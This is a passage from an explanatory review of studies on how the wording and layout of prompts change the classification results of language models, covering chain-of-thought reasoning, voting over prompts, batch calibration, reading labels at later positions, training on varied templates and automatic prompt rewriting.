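Flan-T5 is an instruction-tuned model from Google. Chain-of-thought prompting made all three models more sensitive to the prompt, including the two that also became more accurate. This was unusual, because prompts that gave higher accuracy in the study generally gave lower sensitivity (a correlation of −0.88).

The finding does not directly apply to reworded instructions. Altering a sentence may change its meaning, so a new label can be correct, and a model that reasons may be better at noticing the change. The prompts also contained worked examples with prewritten reasoning. The main results seem to come from random sampling, which raised sensitivity compared with always choosing the most likely token. A chain-of-thought answer involves many more random choices than a single label, so run-to-run variation may explain part of the increase.

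#### A reasoning model with an implausible spread

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, varied the instruction for ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used four kinds of prompt: a plain request, one with the instruction moved in front of the text, one with three worked examples, and one with no explicit instruction. One of the ten is a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. The table compares its spread, in percentage points, with that of an ordinary Qwen model of similar size.

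| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.6 | 9.6 |
| MNLI | 53.8 | 21.8 |
| AG News | 75.4 | 23.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 4.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 26.0 | 18.8 |

The reasoning model has the largest spread of all ten models on every dataset, probably because some prompts led it to answer immediately and others didn't. Its spread of 91.6 points on SST-2 means that its accuracy under the worst prompt was at most 8.4%. Random guessing between the two labels would be right about half the time, so the model must have failed to give a usable label for most sentences under that prompt. The researchers allowed only 32 tokens for the answer, and a model that starts by reasoning will often run out of space before it reaches a label. The spread is therefore weak evidence that training a model to reason makes its classifications more sensitive to prompts.

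Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar problem in their own scoring of chain-of-thought answers. On ARC-Challenge, five ordinary models averaged 79.6% accuracy with the other prompts and 14.2% with the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scoring rule accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter, but the models often gave the letter in the middle of a sentence. When the researchers appended a cue for the final answer to the same reasoning and forced the model to choose a letter, accuracy rose to 80.8%. They left the chain-of-thought prompt out of their spreads because including it would have made reasoning appear to cause a large loss of stability that came almost entirely from the scoring.

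#### Different wordings of the reasoning cue

The wording of a request for reasoning may affect the results. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested four common versions of the cue with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets. The differences were typically small, and no version was consistently best. By contrast, Kojima's GPT-3 model lost 21 points on arithmetic when the cue was changed to "Let's think". The 2024 experiment varied only how the model began its reasoning, so it does not show whether reasoning makes the model less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the prompt.

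*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested one such change, the position of the answer options. Raising one model's reasoning setting did not reduce its tendency to choose answers by their position. However, even at the highest setting the model reasoned on only 21.8% of the prompts, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if it had reasoned every time.

#### Paraphrased questions

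*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without long reasoning. The models answered factual questions and mathematics problems in their original form and in several paraphrases. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks screened them. Human annotators confirmed that both versions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of about 1,250 sampled pairs, so these paraphrases are more trustworthy than most.

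The researchers measured how often the result for the original question differed from the most common result across its paraphrases. On average over the four datasets, reasoning lowered this mismatch rate and raised accuracy, but considerable instability remained. Larger models also did better on both measures.

Higher accuracy may explain part of the improvement in consistency. The measure mainly records whether an answer is right, so a model that is nearly always right has little room to be inconsistent. If each answer has an independent 70% chance of being right, two answers to the same question differ in correctness 42% of the time, compared with less than 10% if the chance is 95%. Two of the four datasets are mathematics problems, where reasoning tends to help accuracy most. In a classification task where reasoning does not improve accuracy, the gain in consistency could be much smaller.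 The experiment also reworded the questions, not the instruction.

#### Current GPT, Claude and Gemini models

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) is the only one of these tests to include all three commercial families. It compares five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) with reasoning on and off. The models judged 100 moral scenarios, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings with the same meaning. The table shows for how many of these ten pairs each model gave both wordings the same verdict, and the average number of reasoning tokens it used when reasoning was on.

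| Model | Same verdict, reasoning off | Same verdict, reasoning on | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 9 | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 | 9 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 10 | 2,639 |

Overall, the verdicts matched in 48 of 50 cases without reasoning and 46 of 50 with it. The models were already so consistent that reasoning could hardly have made them more so, and with ten pairs per model, a difference of one pair is too small to show which family is more stable. The comparison is also weak for Claude and Gemini, because Claude wrote so little that it can barely have reasoned, and Gemini's lowest setting reduces reasoning without switching it off.

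Ten other scenarios each had three versions that differed in a detail about the people involved, such as their nationality, age or occupation. Across the five models, this gave 50 cases. The verdict varied between versions in 9 cases without reasoning and in 5 with it. DeepSeek's count fell from three to one, GPT-5.5's and Qwen's fell from two to one, and Claude's and Gemini's stayed at one. Reasoning may therefore reduce the effect of irrelevant details, although some of these details, such as a person's criminal history, may reasonably affect a moral judgement.

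Madur also measured agreement between the five models. Across all 100 scenarios, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. Some increase was likely on any second run, because these scenarios were selected for disagreement. On the 79 scenarios where all five models agreed without reasoning, one model differed from the others on four with reasoning.

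## Trials of other ways to make classifications stable

Rewording the prompt can still change some labels after a researcher has settled the codebook and decided whether the model should reason. Other remedies combine the answers to several prompts, correct the model's label probabilities, or train the model further. Many need full label probabilities or the model's weights, which most users of GPT, Claude and Gemini cannot get.

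### Voting over several prompts

In voting, the researcher classifies each text with several differently worded prompts and keeps the most frequent label. This method needs only the labels that a model writes, so it works with any model. Self-consistency repeats a single prompt, so it averages out only chance variation between runs, whereas voting over prompts also averages out some of the effect of wording.

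Suppose three prompts each label 80 of 100 film reviews correctly, and a majority vote decides the final label. If no two prompts get the same review wrong, at least two are right about every review, so the vote labels all 100 correctly. If all three get the same 20 reviews wrong, the vote still labels only 80 correctly. If they share ten errors and have no other overlap, the vote labels 90 correctly.

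Prompts that all leave out the same information are likely to share errors. In the experiment by Errica and colleagues, for example, all 30 rewordings gave the same wrong answer about the colour of indigo because none of them said how to label colours, so a vote over them would also have been wrong.

### Robustness methods on 52 tasks

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on the same 33 classification tasks and 19 multiple-choice tasks. Each task had up to 1,000 texts, and the subjects included logic, reading comprehension and the detection of harassment. The eight main models were two sizes of Gemma 2, three of Llama 3 and three of Qwen 2.5, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers varied only layout, such as spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options, and measured how much the results varied across ten formats.

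These results are not zero-shot, because the baseline prompts contain two worked examples. Pecher and colleagues found that examples and calibration correct largely the same problem, so calibration could have a different effect on prompts without examples.

| Method | Models with a significantly lower spread than the baseline | Accuracy compared with the baseline | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
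| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight | Label probabilities |
| Averaging over formats | 4 of 8 | Lower | Label probabilities |
| Training on varied formats | 1 of 8 (higher on another) | Much higher | Model weights and labelled texts |

Batch calibration did best. It estimates the model's bias towards each label from a batch of B real, unlabelled texts:

adjusted score of label y = log p(y | x) − (1/B) × Σ log p(y | xᵢ)

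The model then chooses the label with the highest adjusted score. This takes almost no extra computation, but it assumes that the categories are about equally common. If 90 of 100 reviews are positive, "positive" will rightly have a high average probability, but the correction will still push some positive reviews towards "negative".

To test this weakness, Seleznyov and colleagues removed texts until the largest category made up 90% of each task. They ranked the baseline and four methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient, an accuracy measure suited to uneven categories. Batch calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while the uncorrected baseline's improved from 2.9 to 2.7. On uneven data, leaving the probabilities uncorrected therefore worked better on average than batch calibration. Social science categories are often this uneven, as in the bragging dataset used by Mu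 and colleagues.

Averaging probabilities over formats reduced accuracy because one format in the set sometimes did badly. If two formats give "positive" a probability of 0.55 and a faulty one gives it 0.05, the average is 0.38 and the label becomes "negative". A majority vote would still choose "positive", because two of the three formats favor it.

The experiment also included sensitivity-aware decoding, which replaces random tokens in the input and penalises labels whose probabilities change a lot. It needs label probabilities and several runs per text, and it had the worst average rank on both even and uneven data.

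The training method used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training raised accuracy because the model learned from labelled texts, but it rarely reduced the spread. Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers made both accuracy and spread worse than training on varied formats alone. When the training texts came from a different collection, accuracy fell below the baseline.

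#### Written answers and label probabilities

All eight models were more sensitive to layout when the researchers scored written answers instead of label probabilities. For the larger Gemma model, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with probabilities.

Hua and colleagues found the reverse, also with a Gemma 2 model, but they used a second language model to judge the answers. Seleznyov and colleagues required the written answer to match the reference exactly after some normalisation, so a correct choice inside a longer sentence could count as an error. Much of the instability that Seleznyov and colleagues found in written answers may therefore come from the scoring. Using a second model to judge the answers is another remedy that works with closed models.

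#### GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

For budget reasons, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much larger open-weight model DeepSeek V3 on only ten of the 52 tasks. The prompts in these tests also contained worked examples. Spreads are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread | Accuracy with voting | Spread with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 | not tested | not tested |
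| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 | 74.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 | 62.5% | 1.8 |

The spread still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks for both large models. Majority voting over formats reduced the spread in 19 of 20 model-task combinations but hardly changed accuracy. GPT-4.1 was wrong on more than a third of the texts with or without voting, so most of its errors must have been common to the different formats.

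### Reading the label from later positions

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, attribute much of prompt sensitivity to reading label probabilities only at the first position after the prompt. The probabilities there depend heavily on the prompt's last words. In their example, the model chooses between "tree", "insect" and "grass". When the prompt ends with "It is a", "tree" gets 83% of the three labels' combined probability. When it ends with "It is an", "insect" gets 90%, largely because of grammar. The label may also belong later in the sentence, after words such as "a very".

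To find the probability of a label at a later position, one would have to consider every sequence of words w that the model might write first:

P(label at position i | x) = Σ P(w | x) × P(label | x, w)

There are far too many sequences to run, so the researchers fill the gap with placeholder tokens, using the token that LLaMA 2 reserves for unknown text. Because the model already makes a prediction after every input token, one run gives label probabilities at all the later positions.

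They tested the method on seven datasets with about 30 prompts each. For LLaMA-2-13B, average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.7%, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 10.2 points to 0.9. For the 70-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 67.5%, but the standard deviation fell only from 9.0 to 6.0 points, and on two of the three sentiment datasets it rose by more than a third.

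The gains partly depend on a setting that determines which later positions count. This setting ranged from 4 to 497 across datasets and models, and finding the best value for a new collection would require labelled texts. However, Qian and colleagues report that using the same value for all datasets still beat the usual method on average, and that this held for a wide range of values.

Removing the prompt and giving the model only the text left accuracy about the same. On film reviews from IMDb, LLaMA-2-13B reached 82.5% without a prompt and 82.3% with one. The method therefore seems to achieve stability by making the prompt matter less. That is useful when the prompt is an arbitrary cue, as it was here, but a researcher who adds a category definition wants it to affect the labels. The experiment did not include prompts with definitions or lists of labels.

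#### Why a later test failed

In the comparison of remedies by Pecher and colleagues, this technique often lowered accuracy. The conflict has three possible explanations:

- **Prompts.** Pecher's team took some of its minimal prompts from earlier work, including that of Qian's team, so the bare cues probably explain little. Their instruction prompts are different. When a prompt asks directly for a label, the first position is the right place to look, and later ones may only add noise.
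- **Models.** Qian's team tested only LLaMA 2. In the later test, accuracy sometimes fell below chance with LLaMA-3.2-3B. LLaMA 3 has no dedicated token for unknown text, so the method needs a substitute that the model may treat as ordinary content. Pecher's team mentions the difficulty of finding suitable empty tokens for each family.
- **Implementation.** For LLaMA-2-13B, Qian's team read a single position that depended on the length of the text. For the larger model, they took a vote over a range of positions and added calibration. Pecher's team describes the method as combining the probabilities across the added tokens, which could include positions where the predictions are poor.

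Differences in models and implementation seem the more likely causes, but the published comparison cannot separate their effects. The most direct test would be to run both implementations with the same prompts on LLaMA-2-13B, which appears in both experiments. The answer makes no practical difference to users of GPT, Claude and Gemini, because the method needs label probabilities at many positions and control over individual input tokens, which they do not have.

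### Training a model to ignore phrasing

Training could make a model itself less sensitive, so that users would not have to correct its output. In the thesis on prompt-agnostic models, Sadrieh trained two small and two 8-billion-parameter base models from the Llama and Qwen families on 48 datasets, whose tasks differed from those in the test data. The basic objective is that of ordinary instruction tuning, to make the correct answer as probable as possible, but each text appears in several templates:

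loss = −average of log p(correct answer | text in template l), over all texts and templates

Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method resolves conflicts between templates that push a parameter in opposite directions. It discards the smallest 20% of each template's adjustments, finds the direction with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three templates push a parameter by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6, the plain average is +0.07, while Prompt-TIES uses +0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random.

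Sadrieh measured stability by the variance of a text's score across templates, averaged over the texts that the model classified correctly under at least one template. On the two small models, both methods gave roughly half the variance of the other training methods. This advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which was used only on the larger models, but the difference in model size could also be the cause.

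Part of the improvement may come from texts that dropped out of the measure. If training makes the model always misclassify a text that it sometimes got right, that text no longer counts, and the average variance falls. Sadrieh inspected six unstable examples. Prompt-TIES made the answers to four of them identical under every template, but at least one of those answers was wrong. The gain in stability also came with some loss of accuracy on Llama, but not on the small Qwen model.

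The methods hardly reduced the difference between the best and worst templates over a whole dataset. Across the methods, it remained between 34% of the average score for the larger Llama model and 57% for the smaller one. These scores measure the overlap between the model's written answer and the correct one. When Sadrieh instead had the models rank the possible answers by probability, the differences between templates shrank, so some of the remaining gap comes from the form of the written answer.

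#### Simpler training schedules

A companion paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), compares simpler ways to train on several templates. It found that using one template per batch of training texts worked at least as well as most of the more elaborate methods. Compared with training on a single template per dataset, this raised the smaller Llama model's score with the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst templates had been 0.419, so it would still be 0.266 even if the best score had not improved.

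They also tested a penalty for differences in output probabilities across templates, and another that pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together. Both penalties changed the quantities they targeted during training, but the effects mostly did not carry over to new tasks.

Including four worked examples in the prompt was a serious alternative to training only for Qwen3-8B, which was already capable before training. With the examples, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 0.660, compared with 0.634 for single-template training and 0.673 for the best multi-template method.

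#### A narrower task

Training on varied prompts has looked more successful within a single task. Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025), in *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, trained models to label the columns of tables. An existing system without this training labelled a column containing "on-schedule" as "Status Type" under one prompt and "Date" under an equivalent one. Models trained on several prompt templates had stable F1 scores across prompts, and scored higher than models trained on one template.

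Seleznyov's team also fine-tuned models with LoRA on varied formats, but this rarely reduced the spread. The column-labelling models specialised in one kind of task, which may explain their better result, but the templates and training data also differed. Both studies trained their models on labelled texts, so the classification is no longer zero-shot.

All these training methods need access to the model's weights. Some developers of closed models offer training as a service, but Seleznyov and colleagues point out that customers usually have little control over the training. Sadrieh has released the trained models, but none has more than 8 billion parameters.

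### Whether better prompts are more stable

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose that performance and stability go together. They took 12,000 requests for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. The variants paraphrased the request, added irrelevant background, changed its style, made it vaguer or introduced typos. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

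For each request, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 11 scores. Across requests, the best-fitting line was:

mean = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in the means (a correlation of −0.84). Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that prompts that perform better on average are more robust.

A ceiling on the scores could produce almost the same line. Suppose the model scores 94 whenever it understands a request, and that six of the 11 versions confuse it and lose d points each. The mean is then 94 − 0.545d and the standard deviation is 0.498d, which gives:

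mean = 94 − 1.095 × standard deviation

In this example, requests differ only in how badly the confusing versions fail. Each failure lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation because both come from the same 11 scores. The comparison also covers different tasks, so a high mean may reflect an easy request instead of a well-worded one.

The study split the requests at the median of each measure and found 3,247 with high means and low variation. About 3,000 would be expected if the two measures were unrelated, and about 4,900 if they had a correlation of −0.84 and bell-shaped distributions. Much of the correlation may therefore come from a minority of requests with very low means and very large variation.

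In classification, too, high accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be, but it doesn't explain every difference in stability. Seleznyov's team found that GPT-4.1 was only 2 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its spread was about a sixth as large. DeepSeek V3 was far more accurate than GPT-4.1 but slightly less stable.

#### A program that rewrites prompts

Xie and colleagues also built the Prompt-Refining Agent, a program that rewrites a request with more technical terms and explicit directions. They tested it on six kinds of task with 2,000 samples each. The table gives the scores from the model that judged the answers.

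| Task | Mean, original | Mean, rewritten | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Variation fell on every task, including the two where average performance also fell. A ceiling effect cannot explain those two results, and they contradict the proposed law.

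The program changes what the prompt asks for. In one example, it turns a request for a Python function that sorts a list into a request for one that uses QuickSort. This removes a choice that the original prompt left to the model, so the answers vary less.

Rewriting prompts requires no access to a model's internals, so anyone could try it with GPT, Claude or Gemini. But none of the six tasks was text classification, where the nearest equivalent would be to define the categories more narrowly. Narrower definitions could make labels more stable but less faithful to what the researcher meant to measure, much as rewriting the creative prompts led to more uniform but lower-scoring work.
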